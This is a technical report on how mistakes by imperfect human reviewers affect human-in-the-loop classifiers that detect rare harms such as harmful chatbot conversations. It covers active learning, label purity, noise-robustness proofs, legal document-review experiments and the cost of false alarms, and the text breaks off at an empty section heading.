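# Imperfect human reviewers in human-in-the-loop detection: how their errors affect detectors and how robust the gains from their feedback are

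## How a human-in-the-loop detector works and where reviewer error enters

A human-in-the-loop detector is a classifier that sends some cases to human reviewers and then learns from their decisions or defers to them. Companies use these detectors to moderate content and catch fraud, and lawyers use them to find relevant documents in large collections. Reviewers miss some true cases and flag some harmless ones. There is disagreement about how much harm these errors do, and much of it stems from differences in how rare the target is and how the system uses each human decision.

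Suppose a company runs an AI chat system and wants to find harmful conversations, such as those in which a user seeks help to hurt someone. The prevalence, π, is the share of conversations that are harmful, here 1%. The detector gives each conversation a score and flags those that score above a threshold. At that threshold, its true positive rate, T (also called sensitivity or recall), is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its false positive rate, F, is the share of harmless conversations it flags. A human reviewer reads a conversation and labels it positive, meaning harmful, or negative. The reviewer's true positive rate, r, is the share of harmful conversations they label positive, and their false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless ones they label positive.

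Lowering the threshold raises T and F together. Each possible threshold gives one point on the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots T against F. The curve's shape depends only on how well the scores rank harmful conversations above harmless ones.

When the target is rare, only the part of the curve where F is low is useful. Suppose a stream contains a million harmless conversations and about 10,000 harmful ones. At F = 1%, the detector raises 10,000 false alarms. If T is 70% at that point, the review queue holds 17,000 conversations, of which 41% are harmful. At F = 0.1%, there are only 1,000 false alarms. If T drops to 40%, the queue is 80% harmful, but the detector misses 6,000 harmful conversations. Operators therefore set the score needed for a flag high enough to keep the false-positive rate low, at perhaps 1% or 0.1%. In this report, the feedback gain is the rise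 in T at a fixed F that comes from training on reviewers' labels. Accuracy is no substitute for this measure because, as Silcock and Löwe (2026) point out in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, a classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 − π, which is 99% here.

Some kinds of harm have a prevalence well below 1%. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. Human attention is also scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

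### One round of active learning

A detector needs examples of what it is looking for, and random sampling supplies very few. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 random labels yield about ten positives. Active learning lets the current detector pick the cases that people label next. In the running example, a round might go like this:

1. Score. The detector scores every unlabelled conversation from the past week.
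2. Select. A selection rule picks a batch, say 1,000 conversations.
3. Label. Reviewers read the batch and label each conversation.
4. Retrain. Engineers add the new labels to the old ones and train the detector again on the full set.
5. Reset the threshold. The retrained detector spreads its scores differently, so the old cut-off no longer flags 1% of harmless conversations, and the engineers have to find the one that does.

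The last step, applying cut-offs to the scores, is easy to overlook. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that sorts job applicants' CVs into four tiers by fixed cut-offs on a probability. In their simulations, the tool ranked CVs almost equally well after 24 labels and after 120. Yet the share of CVs in the two extreme tiers rose from 4% to 60%, because the classifier's probabilities had moved closer to 0 and 1 and crossed the cut-offs.

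The selection rule makes a large difference. Lewis and Gale (1994) compared two rules in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Relevance sampling sends people the cases with the highest scores, while uncertainty sampling, which they named, sends the cases whose estimated probability is closest to 0.5. They trained classifiers to recognise ten rare topics among 319,463 newswire titles, starting from three positive examples and adding 996 labels in batches of four. Uncertainty sampling did better on all ten topics, although nothing worked on one of them. For stories about Burma, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) of 0.65, compared with 0.20 for relevance sampling and 0.46 for training on every title in the collection.

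High-scoring cases tend to resemble what the detector has already seen, so labeling another one gives the detector little new information. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) reports the same weakness in most of its comparisons. But in its two most imbalanced collections, the two selection rules performed about equally because so few documents scored high that both rules selected much the same ones.

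Uncertainty sampling can also miss kinds of harm that are absent from the classifier's training examples. Silcock and Löwe tested it at about 1% prevalence with a more modern language model. On news topics it beat random sampling, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.52, but on hate speech against religious groups it did worse, with 0.05 against 0.13. When the starting examples of hate speech all targeted Muslims, the final classifier found 2% of the hate speech aimed at other religions, compared with 17% under random sampling. A classifier can give unfamiliar kinds of harm confidently low scores, so uncertainty sampling seldom selects them for review, and even a perfect reviewer could not have fixed this.

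### OpenAI's 2023 moderation pipeline

The text classifier that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2023 is an industrial-scale example of the loop. It scored text in eight categories, including self-harm, violence and hateful threats. For categories that started with almost no data, the team had GPT-3 write examples. OpenAI has since moved to a model that also takes images, which it describes in *Omni moderation information for developers* (2026).

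In each round the team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal details and scored the texts with the latest model. They then selected texts for labelling in three ways. They chose some at random, so that part of the training data kept the make-up of real traffic, some from those that scored above a threshold, and some with scores nearest 0.5. The last two methods follow Lewis and Gale's two rules. The team changed the mixture of the three over time.

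The researchers tested the active learning strategy over three rounds, starting with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round, they scored 500,000 production texts and labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts selected by active learning received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%. Active learning also improved the detector more than random selection did in every category.

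The team learned little from checking a random sample of annotators' work, because nearly all of it consisted of easy negatives, on which everybody agrees. Instead, for each category, an auditor re-read ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten to which the model gave a probability above 50%. The team also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Where a model and a label disagreed, an auditor checked a portion of the disputed texts, and if more than 30% of the texts checked were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disputed texts. This is a form of adjudication, in which a case that two judges disagree on goes to a third.

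### Teacher, judge and examiner

A reviewer's label can be used to train the detector, to decide the final outcome of a case, or to measure the detector's performance. One person may label for all three purposes, and the same error does different harm in each.

Suppose a reviewer labels a harmless conversation harmful. If the label is used for training, it is one bad example among thousands, and its effect on the detector's ranking depends on the other examples. If the reviewer makes the final decision, a user wrongly loses an account or gets a visit from the police, and correct labels on other conversations don't make up for that. If the label is used to evaluate the detector, and the detector had rightly given the conversation a low score, the conversation is counted as a harmful one that the detector missed, so T looks lower than it is. Now suppose the reviewer labels a harmful conversation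 harmless. In training, the detector loses one of its few positive examples. If the reviewer makes the final decision, the harm is allowed to stand. In evaluation, if the detector had flagged the conversation, the correct flag is counted as a false alarm.

Most people picture human oversight as a person judging cases that a classifier has flagged. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, OpenAI describes expert review that happens only when a classifier flags potential abuse. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), when OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images in November 2026, approval for access required a way to review and report flagged content. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) formally model this job with two thresholds.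 The system rejects cases below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. They assume that the person makes no mistakes, so every case sent for review is decided correctly.

Published performance figures are worth examining because they influence how detection systems are designed. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that these figures help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review. But the figures can depend on the reviewers as well as the detector. One early partner, fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the image classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers who confirm 90% of true positives (r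 = 0.9) and 5% of false positives (f = 0.05) would confirm 72% of a queue in which 79% of the cases were truly positive.

The jobs also compete for the reviewer's time. Lewis and Gale noted that a sample chosen for training is not random, so estimating a classifier's effectiveness from it would need new methods. In the CV tool, Mohammadi and colleagues found that training the model conflicted with judging candidates, because the same person labels CVs and reads the promising ones. Half the pool was relevant, but 120 readings chosen by uncertainty sampling turned up only 22 relevant candidates. To find 95% of the relevant candidates, a committee had to read 82% of the pile with uncertainty sampling, 69% with random labelling and 65% with no labelling. When the target is rare, uncertain cases usually include a higher share of positives than the stream does, so less time is wasted, but reading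 borderline conversations that the detector has not flagged still leaves less time for the queue.

### The fixed-rate reviewer and label purity

*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) notes that the conventional active learning set-up treats the people who label as infallible. The simplest way to add reviewer error is to model a fixed-rate reviewer, who errs at random with the same r and f on every case. Some models use a single noise rate, such as α in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), which is the chance that a label differs from the truth. If α is the same for every case, r = 1 − α and f = α.

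With a fixed-rate reviewer, it is simple to work out how far a positive label deserves belief. Pick a case at random. The chance that it is truly positive and the reviewer labels it positive is πr. The chance that it is harmless and the reviewer labels it positive anyway is (1 − π)f. Label purity, the share of positive labels that are correct, is therefore

purity = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A reviewer with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Most people would call this reviewer careful. In 10,000 random conversations at 1% prevalence, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Purity, the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful, is 90 out of 585, or 15%. If 30% of the conversations in the queue are truly harmful, the same reviewer's purity rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035),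 or 89%.

At 1% prevalence, low purity comes almost entirely from f. A reviewer who caught every harmful conversation (r = 1) but kept f at 0.05 would reach a purity of only 17%. Reaching 50% with r at 0.9 would require an f of about 0.009. Selection therefore helps partly because it raises the prevalence among the cases that people read. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives the usual explanation for uncertainty sampling, which is that the two classes tend to be more evenly mixed near the boundary between them.

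Using the same r and f in the stream and in the queue assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the truth about a case, the reviewer's chance of error is the same whether or not the detector got it wrong. If the harmless conversations that fool the detector also tend to fool people, f is higher in the queue than in the stream, and 89% is too optimistic.

OpenAI's figures suggest that f can be very low on ordinary traffic. A reviewer who flagged 5% of harmless texts would flag roughly 5% of a random sample even if every text in it were harmless. Markov and colleagues' annotators gave an undesired label to 3.4% of their random sample and the self-harm label to just 0.09%, so their f for self-harm on random text cannot have been much above 0.09%. It may well have been higher on the borderline texts that uncertainty sampling sent them. A model that gives the reviewer a fixed error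 rate cannot represent that difference. The alternative is case-dependent error, where the chance of a mistake varies with the case, the workload or what the reviewer is shown.

There are three views of how reviewer error affects a detector. The first is that the gains from feedback survive ordinary error, because a detector trained on many labels can still learn to rank harmful cases above harmless ones when a fair number of the labels are wrong. The second is that small error rates do large damage when the target is rare, because even with a low f, many of the cases labeled positive can be harmless. The third is that fixed error rates misdescribe real reviewers, whose mistakes cluster on hard cases and change with conditions such as fatigue, so no single pair of r and f will predict how useful their feedback is.

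## The case that the gains survive ordinary reviewer error

At 1% prevalence, a reviewer with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 is wrong about 85% of the conversations they label harmful. Such labels can still train a detector, because it only has to rank harmful conversations above harmless ones. It can learn to do so if reviewers label dangerous-looking conversations harmful more often than innocent-looking ones. A short proof shows that random errors preserve this pattern. In document review experiments, labels from people who missed much of the relevant material still produced good rankings.

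### Why random errors leave the ranking intact

Let η (eta) be the probability that a conversation is harmful, given everything the detector can see about it. If 30 of every 100 conversations that look like this one are harmful, η is 0.3. As in the purity formula, a fixed-rate reviewer's positive label is either a correct catch, which has probability rη, or a false alarm, which has probability f(1 − η). Together:

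P(positive label) = rη + f(1 − η) = f + (r − f)η.

This is a straight line from f at η = 0 to r at η = 1. If r is greater than f, the line slopes upwards, so conversations that are more likely to be harmful are more likely to get a positive label. The table applies the formula to four invented kinds of conversation, for a careful reviewer (r = 0.9, f = 0.05) and a poor one (r = 0.5, f = 0.2).

| Kind of conversation | η | Positive labels, careful reviewer | Positive labels, poor reviewer |
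|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a soup recipe | 0.01% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Plots a crime novel | 2% | 6.7% | 20.6% |
| Asks which poisons are hard to detect | 30% | 30.5% | 29.0% |
| Names a victim and asks for a dose | 90% | 81.5% | 47.0% |

Both reviewers put the four kinds in the right order. Suppose a detector has a flexible enough model and enough labels to learn the percentages in either of the last two columns. Its scores will differ from η, but sorting conversations by score gives the same order as sorting them by η. The ROC curve depends only on the order, so T is the same at every F, including 1% and 0.1%. No detector working from the same information could do better, because sorting by η gives the highest possible T at each F. (Statisticians know this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

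Even a reviewer who catches only three harmful conversations in ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in ten satisfies the proof's condition that r > f. The formula does not include the prevalence of harmful conversations. The result also holds when active learning chooses which conversations people read, as long as it chooses them based on information available to the detector, because the choice then doesn't change the chance that a given conversation gets a positive label.

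A detector can learn a perfect ranking even when 85% of the positive labels are wrong, because the wrong ones are spread evenly over the harmless traffic. Soup recipes, homework questions and holiday plans each get positive labels 5% of the time, while the correct positive labels are concentrated in a few kinds of conversation. With enough data, the detector can learn that 5% is the background rate and that a rate well above it is a sign of harm.

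### Balanced error and the area under the curve

Scott, Blanchard and Handy published a more general version of this argument in 2013, for asymmetric noise, where the two kinds of error have different and unknown rates. The extended paper, *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016), treats the labelled data as two contaminated piles. A share a of the positive pile is really harmless, so label purity is 1 − a, and a share b of the negative pile is really harmful. The paper proves that if a + b is less than 1, the best ranking learned from the contaminated piles has the same ROC curve as the best ranking learned from clean ones. For a fixed-rate reviewer, this condition is equivalent to r > f.

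Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved related results for two common measures of performance. One is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. The other is balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. For AUC they showed that

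AUC measured on the reviewer's labels = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*. It considers the probability that a conversation drawn from the positive pile scores higher than one drawn from the negative pile. If both labels are right, this probability is the true AUC. If both are wrong, it is one minus the true AUC. If only one is wrong, the conversations belong to the same class, and it is one half. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives the formula.

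In the running example, a is 0.846 and b is 0.001. A detector with a true AUC of 0.95 scores 0.569 on the reviewer's labels, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 scores 0.561. Both scores are low, but the better detector still scores higher, so an engineer who picks the higher score picks the right detector. But the gap between them shrinks from 0.05 to less than 0.008, and detecting a gap that small takes a lot of labels.

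To minimise balanced error, a detector should flag every conversation whose η is above the prevalence. With noisy labels, it should flag every conversation whose score is above the share of labels that are positive. In the example these cut-offs are 1% and 5.85%, and the same formula, f + (r − f)η, converts the first exactly into the second. Menon and colleagues also proved that, among measures built from the two error rates and the prevalence, this works only for balanced error under every kind of contamination they consider. For any other such measure, finding the best threshold requires some knowledge of the noise or the prevalence.

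They then tested the theory by randomly flipping labels in public data sets and training small neural networks on the results, 100 times for each setting. On a set of emails for spam filtering, the AUC was 0.975 with clean labels, 0.970 with 10% of the positive labels and 20% of the negative ones flipped, and 0.951 with 20% and 40% flipped. For handwritten digits, the figures were 0.991, 0.990 and 0.988. Flip rates of 20% and 40% correspond to a reviewer with r = 0.8 and f = 0.4, which is far worse than any reviewer a company would keep employing.

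This is good evidence that rankings can withstand a lot of random error, but AUC averages T over every value of F from 0 to 1. The part of the curve below F = 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC, so a detector could become useless at F = 0.1% with almost no change in its AUC.

### Accuracy and fixed thresholds do change

Random errors preserve the order of the scores but change their values, so a fixed probability threshold no longer corresponds to the same true probability of harm. To maximise accuracy, a detector should flag conversations that are more likely harmful than not (η above 0.5). On the noisy scores, that cut-off becomes (r + f)/2, which for the careful reviewer is 0.475, close enough to 0.5. But if a reviewer catches only 45% of harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one, the scores run from 0 to 0.45, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 flags nothing, even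 if its ranking is perfect. The cut-off stays at 0.5 only when r + f = 1, meaning the reviewer's error rate is the same on harmful and harmless conversations.

Low cut-offs can fail in the opposite direction. A company might decide to review every conversation that has at least a 5% chance of being harmful. If the detector learned from a reviewer with f = 0.05, it gives all conversations, even harmless ones, a score of at least 5%, so the company ends up reviewing every conversation.

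A threshold set by its false positive rate is safer, though Blanchard and colleagues show that it can shift too. Engineers would normally set it at the score that 0.1% of the conversations labelled harmless exceed. But some of those conversations are harmful ones that the reviewer missed, and they tend to score high. In the example, if the detector actually flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and 40% of harmful ones, it appears to flag 0.14% of the harmless ones. Engineers who trust the labels would then set the threshold a little too high and catch fewer harmful conversations than they could have. All these problems concern where to set the threshold, so engineers can fix them by resetting it with better labels, without retraining the detector.

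### Two tests with real reviewers

The proof assumes random errors and unlimited labels. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reports two experiments on what happens with real mistakes and a limited number of judgments. The setting is technology-assisted review, where a lawyer or archivist uses a classifier to find nearly all the relevant documents in a large collection. The system always shows the reviewer the highest-ranked documents, a method called relevance sampling. It stops some way past the "knee", the point where new relevant documents become scarce.

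The first experiment used 567,528 documents and 49 search topics from TREC 4, an early round of the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US standards institute NIST. For each topic, three NIST assessors had independently judged documents. Cormack and Grossman treated the official assessor's judgments as the truth. They used the second assessor's judgments to train the system and the third's for adjudication, then swapped the two roles, which gave 98 runs. Using separate judgments for training and scoring kept the system from getting credit for copying its trainer's mistakes, which was possible in many earlier tests that used the same judgments for both.

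The averages were as follows, with recall and precision measured on the documents finally selected.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor reads the whole collection | 0.57 | 0.69 | 567,528 |
| Select everything the system shows | 0.94 | 0.06 | 22,911 |
| Select only what the assessor accepts | 0.55 | 0.81 | 22,911 |
| System and assessor, with adjudication | 0.64 | 0.82 | 23,662 |

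An assessor who would have recognised only 57% of the relevant documents trained a system that found 94% of them. When the same assessor then decided which of these documents to keep, recall fell to 55%. The assessor's misses did much more damage to the final selection than to the ranking.

In the adjudicated version, the system counts as voting for every document it showed before the knee and against every document it showed later. If the assessor disagrees with that vote, the other assessor decides. Adjudication took about 750 extra readings per topic. The adjudicated version beat a full manual review on both recall and precision, with about 4% of the reading.

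Topic 239, which Cormack and Grossman present as representative, gives the clearest comparison between a weak assessor and a stronger one. One missed about two-thirds of the relevant documents (recall 0.34, precision 0.88), and the other missed about two-fifths (recall 0.59, precision 0.94). Yet the systems they trained found relevant documents at almost the same pace. With adjudication, the results were again nearly identical, and better than either assessor's own selections.

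These assessors missed a lot but raised few false alarms. Their precision, which is their label purity, averaged 0.69, far above the 15% in the running example. This is partly because TREC assessors read only a pool of documents that search systems have returned, and TREC counts everything else as not relevant, so they had little opportunity to flag an ordinary irrelevant document by mistake. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a low r does little harm to a ranking, but much weaker evidence about the effect of f.

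The result also provides little evidence about very strict thresholds. Cormack and Grossman measured recall and precision, and did not report T at a fixed F. On the table's averages, the system had shown the assessor roughly 4% of the irrelevant documents, or more than 20,000, by the time it stopped. At F = 0.1%, it would have shown about 570.

The second experiment used 401,960 emails from the administration of former Virginia governor Tim Kaine. Roger Christman, the state's senior records archivist, had reviewed all of them as part of his job. He first picked out emails about the Virginia Tech shooting that were subject to a legal hold. He then sorted the rest into archival records and non-records, and marked which records were restricted. At least two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 emails again without seeing his earlier decisions. Two months after that, he made a third blind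 judgment on the 901 emails where the first two differed.

Christman often disagreed with his own earlier decisions. Of the emails that he marked as subject to the hold in at least one of the first two reviews, he marked 81% in both. The figure was 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. His first decisions were used to train the system, his second to adjudicate, and his third to settle disputed emails.

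| Question | Manual review: recall, precision | With the system: recall, precision | Emails read: manual, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to the legal hold | 0.97, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.96 | 401,960, 40,522 |
| Archival record | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.89 | 381,819, 332,410 |
| Restricted record | 0.98, 0.75 | 0.95, 0.80 | 146,594, 38,048 |

Precision rose by five points on each question, and the average change in recall was too small to distinguish from chance. The work fell by 90% for the legal hold but by only 13% for archival records, which made up more than a third of the emails and so left little to skip. The legal hold is the closest of the three to a search for something rare. Christman originally marked 5% of the emails, and about 9% of those marks were wrong, which gives an f of roughly 0.5%. This is a tenth of the figure in the running example.

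One weakness of this experiment is that the same man supplied the training labels, the second opinions and the ground truth, so any mistake he made consistently was counted as correct.

### "Garbage in, garbage out"

In 2013 a company called Catalyst reported that it had trained systems on deliberately wrong judgments and still beaten manual review. Many practitioners had expected bad labels to ruin the result. e-Discovery Team's *Less Is More* (2013), a post on a blog for lawyers, responded by doubting that anything could overcome the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". The post also reports the view of William Webber, an information scientist, that even quite a few mistakes by a trainer might not matter much in some circumstances.

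Cormack and Grossman reject the slogan. They found that "system effectiveness is hardly affected by inferior feedback" and that the system can help correct the feedback. A ranking learned from thousands of judgments reflects what most of them have in common, so a judgment that conflicts with it is worth rechecking. In their view, a team seeking better results should re-read documents the reviewer may have misjudged before reading further down the list.

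The slogan holds for decisions that people make directly. If Christman wrongly marks an email as restricted and nobody checks it, the email stays closed to the public. But the system learns from many emails, so one wrong mark has little effect on how it ranks the others.

Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, found a larger loss. They trained classifiers on some assessors' judgments and scored them against those of a different assessor, whose judgments counted as correct. The classifiers' yes-or-no decisions got significantly worse, while their rankings suffered less, as the theory predicts. But a reader had to go 25% further down the ranking, on average, to find as many relevant documents. All the extra documents are irrelevant, so T stays the same while false alarms rise by at least 25%. A detector can tolerate that, but at a strict threshold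 it might cancel much of the gain from feedback.

### Where the proof can fail

The proof assumes a model flexible enough to learn how the chance of a positive label varies from case to case. Without that flexibility, even a little random noise can ruin a model's accuracy. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for a large family of boosting algorithms. Boosting combines simple rules into a weighted vote and chooses the weights to minimise a total penalty for errors. In this family the penalty is convex, so the penalty for a mistake keeps rising as the classifier becomes more confident in it.

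The counterexample has four data points, all positive and each described by two numbers. One point is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The rule "positive if the first number is above zero" classifies all four correctly. If a small share of the labels is flipped at random, the flipped copies of the point at (1, 0) incur a heavy penalty, because the rule is very confident about that point. The algorithm can reduce the penalty by giving less weight to the first number and more to the second. The point at (γ, 5γ) makes it shift the weights further in that direction, until it misclassifies both points at (γ, −γ), which are half the data. For any noise rate above zero and below one half, some value of γ produces this failure. Neither stopping the training early nor limiting the size of the weights prevents it.

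Long and Servedio's theorem is about accuracy, but the ranking can also fail. If we add a mirror image of each point, with both numbers negated and a negative label, the algorithm chooses the same weights as before, because each mirror image adds the same penalty as the original. The two positive points at (γ, −γ) then score below their negative mirror images at (−γ, γ).

In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) traced the problem to the model, which can only draw a straight line between the classes. They designed a boosting algorithm that can use the same penalties to build other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, the trees learned the best possible predictor whatever the noise rate. This is because, as Long and Servedio had themselves pointed out, a flexible classifier can give every point the same low confidence, so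 no flipped label incurs an especially large penalty.

The choice of loss can also matter, because AUC is hard to maximise directly and engineers minimise a smoother substitute instead. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that a substitute loss is sure to keep the invariance if its penalties for a score and for the opposite score always add up to the same number. The widely used logistic loss lacks this property, and noise can shift its optimum. In the paper's experiments, losses with the property did significantly better on corrupted labels than many standard ones. A fully flexible model with unlimited data would not have this problem, because minimising the logistic loss would recover f + (r − f)η.

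Modern detectors built on language models are much more flexible than a straight line, so Long and Servedio's result is less of a threat to them than to the classifiers of 2009. But a flexible model can memorise individual wrong labels when it has few examples to learn from, and the number of labels is always finite. Menon and colleagues' bound on how far a detector's AUC can fall short of the best possible grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b) when the labels are noisy. In the running example the factor is 6.5, and at low prevalence the number of extra labels needed to make up for it can be very large.

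The last assumption is that errors are random, and there is evidence against it even in studies that favour this view. After his third review, Christman called it "a challenging review", which Cormack and Grossman took to mean that many of the disputed emails were hard to classify rather than misclassified at random. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025), nine lawyers each reviewed 50 contracts for five topics, and the researchers trained separate models on each lawyer's judgments. The models agreed with one another about as much as the lawyers did, and the researchers conclude that the models had picked up their trainers' habits. With plenty of data, training should average out differences that are due only to chance, but with only 50 contracts, some of the disagreement between the models may be due to the small sample.

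Errors that vary from case to case preserve the ranking as long as the chance of a positive label still rises with η. Reviewers who guess on borderline conversations but get the clear ones right meet that condition. It fails when reviewers flag a less harmful kind of conversation more often than a more harmful kind. Suppose 2% of violent fiction is harmful and reviewers flag 40% of it, while 35% of calmly worded questions about poisons are harmful and reviewers flag 30% of them. A detector trained on their labels will rank the fiction above the questions, and more labels from the same reviewers will reinforce that order.

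## The case that small error rates do large damage when positives are rare

The proof that random errors leave the ranking intact, as Blanchard and colleagues state it, assumes unlimited labels, which let a detector pick up any difference between two kinds of conversation, however small. A real company has a fixed number of hours for reading conversations. People who worry about small error rates can therefore accept the proof and still argue that, when the target is rare, no company could realistically collect enough labels to benefit from it.

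Suppose one kind of conversation is harmful 1% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, and reviewers read 1,000 of each. Perfect reviewers would label about ten of the first kind harmful and probably none of the second. The careful reviewer from the running example (r = 0.9, f = 0.05) would flag about 58 of the first and 50 of the second. Chance typically moves the gap between the two counts by about ten, so the kind that is less often harmful would get more flags about one time in five. If reviewers read 10,000 of each kind, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

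### The cost of errors in extra labels

Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. If a label is positive with probability p, its information about p is 1/[p(1 − p)]. The more information each label carries, the fewer labels it takes to estimate p to a given precision.

A perfect reviewer labels a conversation positive with probability η, so each of their labels carries information 1/[η(1 − η)] about η. A fixed-rate reviewer does so with probability q = f + (r − f)η, and their label carries 1/[q(1 − q)] about q. But the detector needs η. When η rises by a small amount, q rises by only (r − f) times as much, and information shrinks with the square of that factor. A noisy label's information about η is therefore (r − f)²/[q(1 − q)]. Dividing the perfect reviewer's information by this gives the number of noisy labels that do the work of one clean label:

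cost = q(1 − q) / [(r − f)²η(1 − η)].

Epidemiologists use the same mathematics to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 1978 correction that subtracts f from the share of people who test positive and divides the result by r − f. With n people tested, the variance of the corrected estimate is q(1 − q)/[n(r − f)²]. With a perfect test, the variance would be η(1 − η)/n, and the ratio of the two is the cost formula.

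The table gives the cost for four reviewers at three values of η.

| Reviewer | η = 0.1% | η = 1% | η = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9, f = 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| r = 0.5, f = 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| r = 0.9, f = 0.01 | 13.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| r = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 66.9 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

At η = 1%, the careful reviewer needs 7.7 times as many labels to match a perfect one. 10,000 of their labels are as useful as about 1,300 perfect ones, which would include only 13 harmful conversations. At a minute per conversation, matching 10,000 perfect labels would take the careful reviewer about 1,280 hours, compared with 167 for a perfect reviewer.

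False alarms cause nearly all of that increase in the number of labels needed. When η is low, a reviewer who never raises a false alarm multiplies the number by about 1/r, so missing half the harmful conversations doubles it. A reviewer who never misses a harmful conversation multiplies it by about 1 + f/η, so at η = 1%, wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 100 also doubles it. False alarms matter more because they come from the much larger pool of harmless conversations, so even a low rate mixes many wrong labels in with the correct positive ones, while misses only reduce the number of correct positives.

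Even an error rate f that looks negligible can matter, because its effect depends on the ratio f/η. Self-harm, for example, appeared in 0.04% of OpenAI's sample of user prompts. At that prevalence, a reviewer with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05% would need 2.7 times as many labels as a perfect one.

When positives are common, misses do more damage than false alarms. At η = 30%, the careful reviewer requires only 1.4 times as many labels, while the one who misses half the harmful conversations requires 2.4 times as many. A team whose reviewers mostly read a queue rich in positives can therefore tolerate some false alarms and should worry more about misses.

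*On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020) cites an earlier study which found that noise in the minority class is much more harmful than noise in the majority class. This seems to conflict with the case that small false-alarm rates do large damage, but the two are compatible if the earlier study compared equal numbers of wrong labels. In 10,000 conversations at 1% prevalence, mislabelling 50 of the 100 harmful ones doubles the labels needed, while mislabelling 50 of the 9,900 harmless ones multiplies them by only 1.5. Each miss therefore does more damage than each false alarm, but reviewers read 99 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so even a low false-alarm rate f produces far more false alarms than misses.

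### Uncertainty about the reviewer's error rates

The cost formula assumes that r and f are known. A detector that only ranks conversations can work without them, because a fixed f adds the same background to every kind of conversation. But estimating how harmful a kind of conversation is requires subtracting f, and at low prevalence a small error in f can be as large as the quantity being estimated.

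In an East African health survey described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study estimated the test's r at 0.94 and its f at 0.03. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The standard error would have been about 1.6 points if r and f had been known exactly. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from f, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

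It is also easy to mistake a small f for zero. *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* points out that a test with an f of 1.5% has a more than 20% chance of producing no false positives in 100 samples from people who were never infected. A moderation team could make the same mistake if it tested a reviewer on 100 harmless conversations and saw no errors. If the reviewer's f is also 1.5%, r is 0.9 and 1% of conversations are harmful, a team that takes f to be zero would estimate that 2.7% are harmful.

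Correcting for precisely known error rates removes this bias but does not recover the lost information. *Understanding the Challenges and Uncertainties of Seroprevalence Studies for SARS-CoV-2* simulated surveys of a population in which 10% had been infected. For a test with low but precisely known accuracy, the corrected estimates centred on 10% but varied a lot from one survey to the next.

### Why the top of the ranking is fragile

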